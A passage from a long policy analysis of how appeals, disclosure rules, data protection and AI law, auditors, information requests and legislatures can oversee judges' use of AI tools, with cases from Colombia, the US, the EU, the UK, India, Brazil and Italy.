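The tenant's missing letter is much harder to expose. If her judgment does not mention it, her lawyer will notice but probably assume that the judge read the letter and found it unconvincing. Appeal judges usually make a similar assumption, since no judgment can discuss every document. Two invented cases were enough to rebut Georgia's presumption that the trial judge had followed the law. Silence about one letter in a 400-page file is weaker evidence, and the tenant cannot strengthen it unless she knows that the judge worked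 from a summary.

Undisclosed AI use hides other errors too. The Colombian judge's mistake about Law 1753 could be traced to a chatbot because he had labelled the passage. Without the label, it would have looked like the judge's own ordinary mistake, and the Corte Constitucional would have had no reason to select the case.

Listing decisions produce no judgment to appeal against. An appeal also needs someone with a reason to bring it. Blanca had won, so she had nothing to gain from questioning the ChatGPT passage. People without lawyers may have a reason to appeal but be unable to, because they may not know how to look up a precedent or that a judge could have cited a false one. Appeals are also slow. Shahid asked the trial court to reopen her divorce in October 2023, and by June 2025 she had won only the right to a new hearing.

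A supreme court's judgment cannot be appealed. The court may be able to reopen it in exceptional circumstances, but the judges who made the mistake, or their closest colleagues, then decide whether the court erred. The supreme courts of India and Brazil both use their own AI tools.

Secret deliberation hides errors at every level of court. Judges who sit together discuss cases in private so they can speak frankly and change their minds, and a losing party generally cannot question a judge about how she reached her decision. If one of three appeal judges brings a flawed AI memo to that discussion, the mistake can influence the other two without leaving a trace in the published reasons. The Colombian court could take the judge's testimony only because he was willing to explain a passage he had already made public.

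### Whether judges should have to disclose

Disclosure would remove some of these obstacles. The Corte Constitucional requires it in unusual detail. A judge must tell the parties that she used AI, explain how the tool works and its limits, say why she needed it and why she is competent to use it, and show what it produced and where that appears in the decision. The justification is that people cannot contest what they do not know about.

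Even the judge who pasted in every question and answer fell short of this standard. The court's own test showed that ChatGPT's answers change with the context, for example if the user says he is a judge or a student, so the transcript alone gave readers only part of the information they needed. The court also wants judges to avoid black-box systems, whose workings nobody can follow. On a strict reading, that excludes every current chatbot, and a judge who tried to comply fully might stop using AI or, more easily, keep using it and stop disclosing it.

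The main objection to disclosure, which underlies the English guidance, is that litigants are entitled to reasons they can test, not to an account of how the judge prepared. Voluntary disclosure also penalizes openness. The Colombian judge was publicly rebuked because he had been open, while a colleague who deleted the questions would not have been.

Whether judges should have to disclose their use of a chatbot depends largely on whether it is more like a clerk or an outside adviser. The Colombian judge compared using it to looking up a document in a library index. Defenders of secrecy tend to compare it to a clerk, who works for the judge and owes her confidentiality. But a chatbot comes from a company outside the court, and many judges have rules about outside advice. American federal judges' code of conduct lets them take written advice on the law from an independent expert only after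 they tell the parties whom they will consult and about what, and give them a chance to respond. A judge who asks a chatbot whether she should grant a claim is doing something close to consulting such an expert.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the tool supplied part of the reasoning or chose what the judge read, as it did in the tenant's case. The comparison does not justify disclosing every use of AI. A judge who asks a tool to shorten the sentences in reasons she has already written has taken no advice on the case, and the parties can read the result.

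A notice to the tenant would help only if somebody could also check the summary. Courts that want to keep the summary from the parties could store it under seal with the case file and let the appeal judges read it if a party gives a specific reason, such as a decisive document that the judgment never mentions. Brazil already has part of this system in its internal logs of AI use. The appeal judges would see only the summary, not the judge's notes or her discussions with colleagues. But this would not help when a judge uses a private chatbot and tells nobody.

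## Data protection law, AI law and public auditors

An appeal court sees only what a judge put in writing, so it will rarely discover that the judge worked from an incomplete summary. Regulators and auditors can usually also examine a public body's software, contracts and records. But most regulators lose that power over courts acting in their judicial capacity (handling and deciding cases). How much they lose depends on how broadly lawmakers and judges define "judicial capacity".

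### Data protection and the meaning of "judicial capacity"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to courts as well as companies and ministries. A court needs a lawful reason to use someone's data, must keep the data secure and may use no more than it needs. But Article 55(3) bars data protection authorities, the public regulators that enforce the GDPR, from supervising how courts use data in their judicial capacity. An EU directive on criminal justice contains the same exclusion.

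The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022). In October 2018 X represented Z at a hearing before the Dutch Council of State, one of the country's highest administrative courts. A journalist there had papers from the case file that showed X's name and address and Z's national identification number. The Council's communication department gave reporters copies of such papers on the day of a hearing and destroyed them that evening.

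X and Z complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no power to handle the complaint and passed it to a data protection committee that the administrative courts had created. The committee passed it to the president of the Council's judicial division. He had already confirmed the practice in a letter to X, and he treated the complaint as being about that letter. After consulting the committee, he published a new policy on access to case files.

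The Court of Justice agreed that the authority had no power. It held that independence covers more than the decision in a particular case, so Article 55(3) excludes any supervision that could influence judges or weigh on their decisions, even indirectly. This exclusion covered helping reporters to follow a hearing. Whether the Council had acted lawfully did not affect who could supervise it.

If the authority cannot supervise copies for the press, it certainly cannot supervise an AI summary of a case file, and it probably cannot supervise a transcript of a hearing. It could still examine a court's payroll system.

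Z objected that the GDPR removes the outside supervisor without requiring countries to provide another. The judges answered that EU lawmakers had meant to rule out only external supervision of courts, not all supervision. But the GDPR's preamble says only that it should be possible to give the task to a body within the judiciary. In the Dutch case, the complaint ended up with the man whose letter had prompted it, although he did change the policy. People can also sue a court for breaking the GDPR, but only if they know what it did with their data.

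The exclusion covers what courts do with data, and probably what a supplier does with it on a court's instructions. If a company used case files to improve a product for its other customers, it would be acting for its own purposes, so the authority could investigate the company.

Countries outside the EU have copied the GDPR, and they may have the same gap in oversight of their courts. According to Albania's entry in the CCJE survey, the national data protection commissioner is expected to oversee any personal data that courts process with AI, under a 2024 law that closely follows the GDPR. If that law includes the GDPR's exclusion for courts' judicial work, the commissioner will have no authority over the tools judges use on cases.

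Even a regulator with full powers might not help the tenant, because data protection law deals well with leaks, excessive collection and false records but less well with omissions.

### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly as a product, so a regulator can examine a court's software without examining its judges. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8 of that list includes tools intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts.

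Whoever develops a high-risk tool and puts it on the market or into service (the provider) must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, here the court, must tell people when such a tool helps to make a decision about them. A tenant in an EU country could therefore receive notice that the English guidance does not provide for.

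The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Tools already on the market by then need not comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

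The exemption applies to a tool's design rather than to individual copies. If a supplier sells a drafting tool to one court in November 2027, it can sell the same design to other courts afterwards without meeting the new requirements until 2030. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, a ban similar to Brazil's. Courts that use AI must also help their staff understand it, but under the 2026 amendments they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

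### Which court tools count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of what point 8 covers. A tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk. So is one that drafts small-claims decisions from templates, because its work is so close to the final decision. Brazil's resolution rates drafting as low risk if the judge gives the instructions, but the EU classifies a tool by the purpose its supplier intends, so one built to draft reasons is high-risk however carefully the judge instructs it.

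The Commission also expects a regulator to assess a tool as a whole. If a product groups similar claims, finds earlier judgments and suggests paragraphs for the decision, the supplier cannot avoid the rules by describing each function separately, even though the grouping alone might be exempt.

Some tools fall within point 8 but are exempt from the duties because they only perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work that a person has finished. A tool that sorts incoming claims by type is exempt, for example, unless it also recommends whether a claim is admissible on substantive grounds. The supplier decides whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasons, register the tool in an EU database and show its assessment to national regulators on request.

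One of the exempt tools compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts that the draft does not address, without suggesting how to resolve them. It might have saved the tenant's case by flagging the landlord's letter. Sparing this tool the heavier duties makes sense because it adds to the judge's reading instead of reducing it.

The Commission's treatment of summaries is less satisfactory. It considers ordinary transcription outside point 8, but says this could change if AI then summarises the transcript or selects its key arguments. On that logic, the tenant's three-page summary is probably high-risk. Yet the Commission excludes a tool that searches the evidence and builds a chronology from it, reasoning that the tool only organises the material. A chronology can omit the landlord's letter as easily as a summary can, and suppliers who want lighter duties have a reason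 to call their products chronologies.

These examples do not settle the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the Commission's classification guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### Who may inspect a high-risk court tool

*Article 74*, the AI Act's main rule on supervision, requires each country to appoint a regulator for high-risk court tools, either the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The authority that turned X and Z away could therefore supervise the software that drafts judgments.

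Article 74 of the AI Act lets the regulator supervise AI tools used in courts, but its work must not affect judges' independence or interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. This limit is narrower than the one in Article 55(3) of the GDPR, which removes the data protection authority's power over courts acting in that capacity. The regulator can get full access to the supplier's documentation and to the data used to train and test the tool. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other tests have failed or proved insufficient.

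This arrangement works best when an outside company supplies the tool. A regulator could ask the supplier for a copy and test it on invented case files, without speaking to a judge. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain the documents through the regulator. But a court that builds its own tool, as many do, is the provider, so the regulator would have to inspect the court itself. A reluctant court could object by citing the broad reading of "judicial capacity" in the Dutch case, although writing software is hardly the same as deciding a case. The difference in wording is a good reason to reject that argument, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

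Ordinary chatbots are harder to classify. A company that sells a general assistant does not intend it for judges, so it need not treat the assistant as high-risk even if a judge privately asks it to draft her reasons. A court that configures the same assistant to draft judgments may itself become the provider.

The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, but left tools for the administration of justice to national regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the regulator for the EU's own institutions, except when the Court of Justice acts in its judicial capacity. The Court is the only EU body with such an exception, and its own judges will define the exception's limit.

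### The United Kingdom, India and Brazil

The UK kept the GDPR's limit after leaving the EU. Under section 117 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner (an office that a 2025 Act replaces with an Information Commission) has no power over personal data that a court or judge processes in a judicial capacity. People can complain instead to the Judicial Data Protection Panel, which the judiciary set up. The 2018 Act also exempts such data from most individual rights, including the right to a copy, so the tenant could not get her summary by making a data request to the court.

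Section 17 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 exempts courts and tribunals from most of the Act's duties when they need the data to perform a judicial function. They remain responsible for protecting the data with reasonable security measures, and for contractors who handle it on their behalf. The central government appoints the members of the regulator, the Data Protection Board, which is a sound reason to limit its power over judges. Under the timetable the government announced in November 2025, the Act's main duties start in May 2027.

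The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations nonetheless require every AI system in the courts to comply with the Act. They also promise "purpose limitation" and "data minimisation" in accordance with it, meaning that courts would use data only for a stated purpose and use no more than necessary. That promise adds little because the Act exempts courts from most of its requirements.

The draft's own rules would go further by barring courts from sending sensitive judicial data to an outside system without written authorisation. Courts would also have to prefer tools that need less personal data and, where feasible, anonymise data before using it for training. The Apex Body would liaise with the Data Protection Board, but the Board would have no power to enforce these rules, and enforcement would stay with the courts' own committees.

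Brazil's general data protection law of 2018 covers the judiciary and has no equivalent of Article 55(3) of the GDPR. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, may warn public bodies, order them to delete data or suspend their processing, but it may not fine them. Criminal investigation and prosecution fall largely outside the law. On paper, the ANPD could order a civil court to stop using a drafting tool that mishandled personal data. But the ANPD belongs to the executive, and the constitution gives oversight of the courts' administration to the CNJ, the judiciary's own council, so a court could make a serious constitutional argument against such an order.

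The United States has no federal data protection authority, and the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal records, does not cover the federal courts.

### A listing tool and a drafting tool

Suppose courts introduce two AI products in January 2028. The first schedules hearings by estimating how long each will take and matching it to an available judge. The second reads the case file and drafts the reasons for a judgment. The table shows which outside regulator could examine each product, assuming India's draft is in force.

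| Regulator | Listing tool | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU country: data protection authority | Doubtful; depends on whether listing counts as judicial activity | No |
| EU country: AI regulator | Little to enforce, since the tool is probably not high-risk | Yes, mainly through the supplier |
| England and Wales: Information Commissioner | Probably not, because judges are responsible for listing | No |
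| India: Data Protection Board | Arguably yes, because the draft treats listing as administration | Data security only |
| Brazil: ANPD | Yes on paper | Yes on paper, but with a stronger constitutional objection |
| United States: federal courts | None | None |

The drafting tool is much closer to the judge's decision than the listing tool, and in the EU it gets more outside scrutiny. The Commission treats software that assigns cases by specialisation, workload or holidays as purely administrative, so it falls outside point 8. It says such software could fall within point 8 if it also assessed whether one judge or a panel should hear a case, or whether the court had jurisdiction.

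A court could then tell the data protection authority that choosing who hears a case, and when, is a judicial matter. The dispute over Poland's case-assignment software shows that this argument has merit. If the court won, the tool would fall outside the AI regulator's remit because it counts as administrative, and outside the data protection authority's because it counts as judicial. No outside regulator would then have clear authority to check whether the tool routinely underestimated the length of trials that need an interpreter.

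India's draft has a similar weakness inside the courts. If the AI Secretariat certifies an administrative tool as reliable, staff no longer have to verify its output before using it. Preparing hearing lists counts as administration, so a certified listing tool could delay the interpreter cases for months before the next yearly audit.

The drafting tool's regulator has broad powers over the product but not over how a judge uses it. It could establish that the software favours employers in dismissal cases and require the supplier to correct the bias, but it could not ask a judge why she accepted a particular paragraph. This limit is sensible because the litigant can challenge the paragraph on appeal.

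### What public auditors may examine

Public auditors have wider access to courts than data protection authorities do because they audit public spending. Auditors can examine whether a court bought software properly and whether the software works, but not whether a judge decided a case correctly.

In the UK, the National Audit Office may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively government departments use their resources, though it may not question the merits of policy. HMCTS, the courts agency, is part of a department, so it is within the office's remit. In 2023 the office reported on the agency's long programme to digitise the courts. It could also examine J-AI, the listing pilot, without reviewing any judicial decisions. It could compare the tool's estimates of trial length with how long the trials took, and check trials that needed an interpreter separately.

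The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can examine the federal courts but not the Supreme Court. In 2022 it reviewed how the courts' Administrative Office managed information technology and recommended creating the post of chief information officer. The federal judiciary has no inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large federal agencies have, so the Accountability Office is the main outside body that can examine its systems. Neither the 2022 review nor the British report of 2023 tested an AI tool that judges use on cases.

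Brazil's constitution expressly lets the federal audit body, the Tribunal de Contas da União (literally a "court of accounts"), inspect the judiciary's administrative units, including their performance. State audit bodies do the same for state courts. These bodies could check whether a court had registered its AI tools in Sinapses by comparing its entries with its software contracts.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General audits spending from the public funds that pay for the courts. The in-house audit rule in the Supreme Court's draft should not stop these audits, because other laws prevail over the draft and the Comptroller's powers come from the constitution and a 1971 statute. The Comptroller could examine an AI summariser's contract, cost and test results without removing its source code from the court.

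Independence is less of an obstacle for these audit offices, since they do not take orders from ministers. But they tend to focus on spending. A chatbot included in an office software package barely appears in a court's accounts, and a tool that a judge's own staff built, like José-40 in Amazonas, may have no contract at all. The tenant's missing letter harms her without affecting the public budget.

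### Requests for information

Freedom of information laws let journalists and citizens ask public bodies for documents, but they treat courts very differently.

In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the Ministry of Justice and so to HMCTS. The Act does not list judges as public authorities, and it exempts documents that exist only because of court proceedings. A reporter could request the error rates from the J-AI pilot, and the ministry would have to release them unless an exemption applied. If she asked why the lead AI judge's steering group had rejected a product, the ministry could reply that it held the papers only on the judges' behalf. Publishing the group's decisions voluntarily would avoid this dispute.

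The US Freedom of Information Act excludes the courts, and judges have read the exclusion as covering the whole judicial branch, including the Administrative Office. FedScoop could therefore ask for the interim AI guidance but had no right to it. New York's freedom of information law also excludes the courts but applies to the office that administers them.

India's Right to Information Act covers the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2019 that even the office of the Chief Justice is a public authority. The court held in 2020 that applicants must generally use the courts' own rules to get papers in a case file. The data protection act has since widened the exemption for personal information, which could make it easier to refuse a request about an individual judge's use of AI. The exemption would not cover a request for the number of errors in the translation tool SUVAS.

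Brazil's Access to Information Law covers the judiciary as well as the executive and the legislature. Anyone can ask a state court which AI tools it runs, what they cost and whether it has audited them, without waiting for the court to register them in Sinapses. The law protects sealed cases and some commercial secrets, so the court could withhold a supplier's code, but it would find it difficult to refuse a list of its tools.

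## Laws, budgets and hearings: what legislatures can do

Legislatures can question judges in public, pass statutes, reject court rules and decide which technology to pay for. They can use these powers to address failures that appeal courts and regulators miss, but politicians can also use them to pressure judges. The fullest example of legislative questioning about AI concerns two orders that American federal judges issued in summer 2025.

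### Two faulty orders

Investors sued the drug company CorMedix for allegedly lying about one of its drugs. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey issued an opinion in the case, and on 22 July the company's lawyers wrote to him about its mistakes. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that the investors had not accused them of making, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotes to judgments that did not contain them, and said judges had let cases go ahead that they had dismissed. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* noted that the lawyers' letter did not mention AI. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter, had it removed from the court's public record of the case and issued a new one in August.

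The other order, issued by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi on 20 July, temporarily blocked a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who appear nowhere in the file. After the state's lawyers pointed this out, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version bearing the original date and removed the first one from the public docket. He called the mistakes "clerical" and declined to explain them.

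An appeal would probably have revealed nothing more. Appeal judges review the order that stands, and both judges had already replaced theirs.

### The senator's questions and the judges' answers

Charles Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025. His letters were requests, not subpoenas. Grassley (2025) asked Neals eight questions and gave him a week to answer. He wanted to know whether anyone had used generative AI and, if so, which tool, whether anyone had entered confidential information into it, who had reviewed the draft, and what had caused each error. He also asked why Neals had removed the opinion from the public record, why the replacement did not mention the original, what he had changed in his chambers since, and whether he let litigants use AI.

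Judge Conrad of the Administrative Office forwarded the replies to the Senate. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His ban on using generative AI to research and draft opinions had been oral, and he had now put it in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information from the docket as the basis for a draft. Both judges wrote that their orders were early drafts that had skipped the usual reviews, and that nobody had given confidential information to the AI tools.

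Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft came to be issued in his name, and neither went through the errors one by one as Grassley had asked. Neals did correct Grassley's claim that the new CorMedix opinion made no mention of the withdrawn one, pointing out that a footnote mentioned it.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him. Staff must also print every cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printouts should expose an invented case or a false quotation, but the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the file to notice a mention of four people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit.

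Neals's written ban has a less obvious gap. He distinguishes drafting with generative AI from using ordinary research tools, which he says now contain AI that users cannot avoid. A clerk who asks a research database to summarise twenty cases could reasonably be unsure which of the two she is doing.

### What the inquiry changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee presented the new chambers rules as a response to Grassley's oversight. The judges' letters suggest that at least some of the rules came earlier, since Wingate wrote that he had acted "immediately" and Neals described steps he had taken since the mistaken filing. The inquiry's clearer achievement was getting the judges to explain what had happened. Until October, the public had only an anonymous report that a temporary assistant to Neals had used AI, and Wingate had refused to discuss his order. Two weeks after Grassley wrote to them,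 both judges had stated on the record which tool was used, what kind of employee used it and which check failed.

In a speech that month, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley raised a problem that his inquiry could not solve. The parties in both cases had good lawyers who could push back. He feared that the same errors in an order against a poor litigant or someone without a lawyer might have gone unnoticed.

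Grassley called for firm guidance from the Judicial Conference and warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem. He praised Judge Cronan of New York for recently requiring lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they had checked their filings. The rule applies to lawyers who appear before Cronan but not to his chambers, though Grassley urged judges to hold themselves to the same standard. Nearly a year later, Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* listed misuse of AI among the hottest topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on judges' use of AI.

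### Evidence to Parliament

In England and Wales, parliamentary committees question the head of the judiciary every year. She answers for the court system, and by convention committees do not ask individual judges to justify their rulings.

On 10 June 2026, the chair of the House of Lords Constitution Committee asked Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, about AI as part of a question on court backlogs (*Annual evidence session with the Lady Chief Justice*, 2026). She replied that England and Wales had "a better grip than nearly any other jurisdiction in the world" on AI, and said its role was to do "the laundry so judges can do the art". She also said that AI might eventually predict which Crown Court cases will end without a trial, for example because the defendant pleads guilty. The chair called her answer "extremely comprehensive and clear", and the next question was about renaming a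 High Court division. None of the nineteen numbered questions was about how often the tools make mistakes.

Grassley could ask precise questions because lawyers for the companies and the state had already found the errors. The peers' committee had no obvious place to start, because no comparable failure by an English judge had come to light. This means Parliament is likely to ask about a harm only after somebody else has discovered it.

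Routine hearings still bring out useful information. In November 2025, Carr told the House of Commons Justice Committee (*Work of the Lady Chief Justice*, 2025) that just under 300 leadership judges had AI functions beyond the Copilot Chat available to every judge. The judiciary was also working with HMCTS on its own tool for all types of court, which would transcribe and interpret hearings, build chronologies and summarise bundles (the sets of documents prepared for a hearing). She reported progress on AI transcripts because an MP had asked about them a year earlier.

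An MP could do the same for summaries. The tenant's judge relied on the kind of summary that the new tool is meant to produce. If the MP asked one year how often the tool omits a decisive document, and promised to ask again the next, the judiciary would have a good reason to test it in between. China's highest court also reports to its legislature every year, but its 2026 report contained one sentence on AI in judging and no error rates.

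### Statutes: Italy, Virginia and Brazil

A statute can impose a duty that judges and court administrators cannot drop. Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which took effect that October, is one of the first national AI laws to deal specifically with courts. Article 15 reserves to magistrates, who in Italy include prosecutors as well as judges, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting judicial measures.

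That sentence protects judges' freedom to decide cases, but the rest of the article gives the government considerable power over their tools. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and support administration. Until the EU's AI Act is fully implemented, the ministry must also authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national digital and cybersecurity agencies. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk court tools to December 2027, so the ministry's temporary power will probably last longer than the Italian parliament expected.

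Suppose an Italian judge used an authorised tool to summarise the tenant's file, and it left out the landlord's letter. She would still have assessed the facts and decided the case herself, as Article 15 requires. The ministry would have chosen the tool, since condensing files simplifies judicial work. Article 15 itself sets no penalty and gives the parties no right to know about the summary. Italy's judicial council, the CSM, issued recommendations on AI to judges in the month the law took effect, but it does not authorise the software.

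Virginia passed a narrower law in 2025, which covers only criminal justice. Judges and other officials must make decisions on matters such as bail, sentencing and parole themselves, rather than leave them to an AI tool. The law also allows people to challenge a tool's recommendation or prediction in any way that existing law permits. A defendant can therefore object to a risk score if his lawyer knows about it, but the law does not require anyone to tell him that a tool produced one.

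Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, on 10 December 2024, and a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, took it up in 2025. The Senate's version classifies systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law as high-risk where there is a risk to individual freedoms or to the democratic rule of law. It excludes tools for administrative tasks from this category.

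The bill could therefore change how Brazilian courts treat drafting assistants, which the CNJ rates as low risk when the judge gives the instructions. Software that drafts a ruling on someone's right to medical treatment helps apply the law and could affect that person's freedom. The bill's rating would conflict with the CNJ's, and a statute outranks a council resolution. A statute would also bind the Supreme Federal Court, which the CNJ cannot regulate, although that court would make the final decision on whether the statute was constitutional. The bill gives the central coordinating role to the data protection authority, which is part of the executive, so courts would have grounds to resist its inspections.

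### Rejecting a court rule

In the United States, Congress can block the rules of procedure and evidence that the Supreme Court prescribes for federal courts under the Rules Enabling Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress, the Judiciary, and Federal Court Procedure* explains that the Court must send a proposed change to Congress by 1 May of the year it is due to take effect. The change then takes effect on 1 December at the earliest, unless Congress passes a law to reject, modify or delay it. Rules on evidentiary privilege, which protects communications such as those between lawyer and client, need Congress's express approval.

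This power resembles a veto, but it requires an ordinary statute, which both houses must pass and the President can refuse to sign. Congress still used it on the first federal rules of evidence, which the Supreme Court sent over in February 1973 after a project that dated back to a 1963 recommendation by the Judicial Conference, according to the Ford Library's file on the bill. The notes to the U.S. Code show that Congress ordered the next month that the rules not take effect until it approved them. Congress then rewrote the rules and enacted them as a statute, which President Ford signed in January 1975. It also amended individual proposals in 1991 and 1994, according to the code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

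The first AI rule in this system is proposed Rule 707. Suppose a prosecutor wants to use a facial recognition match. If an expert presents the match, the prosecutor must show that the method is reliable. If the prosecutor instead calls a technician who ran the software but doesn't know how it works, it is unclear whether the expert standards would apply. Cross-examining the technician would not help the defence much, and nobody can cross-examine the software. Rule 707 would require the prosecutor to meet the same reliability standards either way.

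The judges' advisory committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Its chair summarised the dispute in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A few commentators saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the draft's phrase "machine-generated" was too broad.

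The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to refer to artificial intelligence instead. The new version would ordinarily require an expert, allow other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances, and make the party offering the evidence give the other side reasonable notice. But the committee did not send it forward.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, which points to December 2029 at the earliest. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* said a symposium planned for October 2026 was meant to decide whether rules on AI evidence and deepfakes were needed at all. By November, Law360 reported that officials were close to shelving the project.

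Congress can block only rules it receives, so it cannot use that power to reverse the judges' decision to drop Rule 707. Legislators who disagree with the decision will have to write a rule themselves. Nobody had to submit the interim guidance on judges' own use of AI to Congress either, because it is advice and not a rule of procedure.

### Deciding what to pay for

Even when a legislature cannot tell judges how to use AI, its budget decisions can limit which AI courts can buy. India's e-Courts project, run by the central government's Department of Justice, has been digitising the courts since 2007. Its third phase began in 2023 with a budget of 72.1 billion rupees. According to the Press Information Bureau's government briefing *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), part of that budget is earmarked for "Future Technological Advancement", meaning AI, machine learning and blockchain.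 Government answers to Parliament have put this share at about 536 million rupees, less than 1 per cent of the total.

Even a small share matters, because most of the courts' AI tools come from this project and have to stay within its approved plans. These tools include LegRAA, which analyses documents and finds relevant law, and ASR-SHRUTI, which turns judges' dictation into text. Judges set the policy through the Supreme Court's eCommittee and the High Courts implement it, but the government's project determines which tools there is money to build.

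A High Court might want dictation software and also testers to count how often a summarising tool omits a decisive document. The project already offers the software, but the court would probably have to pay the testers from its ordinary budget, where they would compete with building repairs. The Press Information Bureau mentions a Supreme Court committee that reviews pilots before wider use, but no money for independent testing. Parliament could change this by releasing the AI money only for tools whose error rates the courts publish, which would not tell judges how to decide cases.

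English judges also depend on other people's spending decisions. Carr told the House of Commons Justice Committee that only a lack of resources was stopping the immigration tribunal from publishing its 30,000 or more decisions a year. A judicial taskforce had bid for the money, and there were also bids to extend the tribunal's AI transcription pilot. If the ministry funded the transcription but not the publication, judges would save time, but outside researchers would have little material to study how the transcripts affected asylum decisions.

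### Who should make the rules

Satterthwaite's case for letting judges choose their own AI tools rests largely on judicial independence. There are also practical arguments. Judges know what a useful summary has to contain, and they can rewrite guidance quickly. The senior judges of England and Wales replaced their guidance within six months, whereas Italy's law took about seventeen months from cabinet approval to enactment.

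Carr defended judges' control of their own training on similar grounds. She told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that a proposed judicial training amendment to a recent bill showed an "absolute lack of familiarity" with the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, which makes that training exclusively her responsibility. That responsibility includes any AI training for judges.

Neither expertise nor speed determines who should govern AI in the courts. Judges are experts in cases, not software, and the American judiciary has studied AI evidence for three years without producing a rule. Legislators know even less about software, but they can hire experts to examine the courts' tools.

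The danger of political retaliation is a better argument for self-government. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully suspended Parliament. Its president, Lord Reed, said at the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the President and Deputy President* (2026) that some briefings afterwards had suggested abolishing the court. Carr described a more recent occasion when inaccurate claims in a parliamentary debate immediately led to security threats against judges. She told the House of Commons Justice Committee that such episodes also make it harder to recruit judges, because about 70 per cent of tribunal judges are paid by the day or the case and can stop sitting. A hostile legislature could also use questions about AI to retaliate, by summoning a judge soon after an unpopular ruling to ask whether a chatbot wrote it.

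Grassley appeals to democratic authority, arguing that the Senate confirms judges, "not computer software", to do the work, so it may ask who or what is doing it. He can also point out that Wingate told a senator what he had declined to tell the public. The case gives less reason to suspect partisanship than it might have, because Ronald Reagan, a Republican, appointed Wingate, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, appointed Neals. In India, the legal commentator Singla also favors a role for the legislature, arguing that rules binding lawyers and the public should come from Parliament.

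Judges can answer that legislators often get the facts wrong, as Grassley did about the CorMedix footnote, and that hearings reward dramatic questions more than useful ones. They can add that statutes do not always create the enforceable duties their supporters promise. Italy's Article 15 and Virginia's law both require officials to leave the decision to a human, but neither includes a penalty or a way to check compliance.

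The judiciary's resistance to outside scrutiny can also look self-serving. The Judicial Conference opposes two bipartisan bills that would allow cameras in federal courtrooms, and Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that it now also cites AI deepfakes as a reason. Footage of a witness could indeed help someone fabricate a confession. But English courts already stream some hearings, and the Lady Chief Justice was planning to extend filming to challenges to government decisions.

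The American system for disciplining judges offers a possible compromise. In 1980, Congress set up a complaints system that left judges to investigate and punish their colleagues. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers. Attorneys interviewed for Law360's *Newman's Roadblocks Guide Judicial Conduct Reform Bill* said the system had worked well for nearly 50 years, though the long suspension of Judge Pauline Newman had exposed gaps that a new bill could close.

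The same division would suit AI. A legislature could require courts to register their tools, have outsiders test them on invented case files and publish the results. It could leave judges to write the rules for using AI to decide cases. Judges could still reject a tool the ministry liked, and the public would learn which tools they had accepted and how well those tools worked.

### Keeping out of live cases

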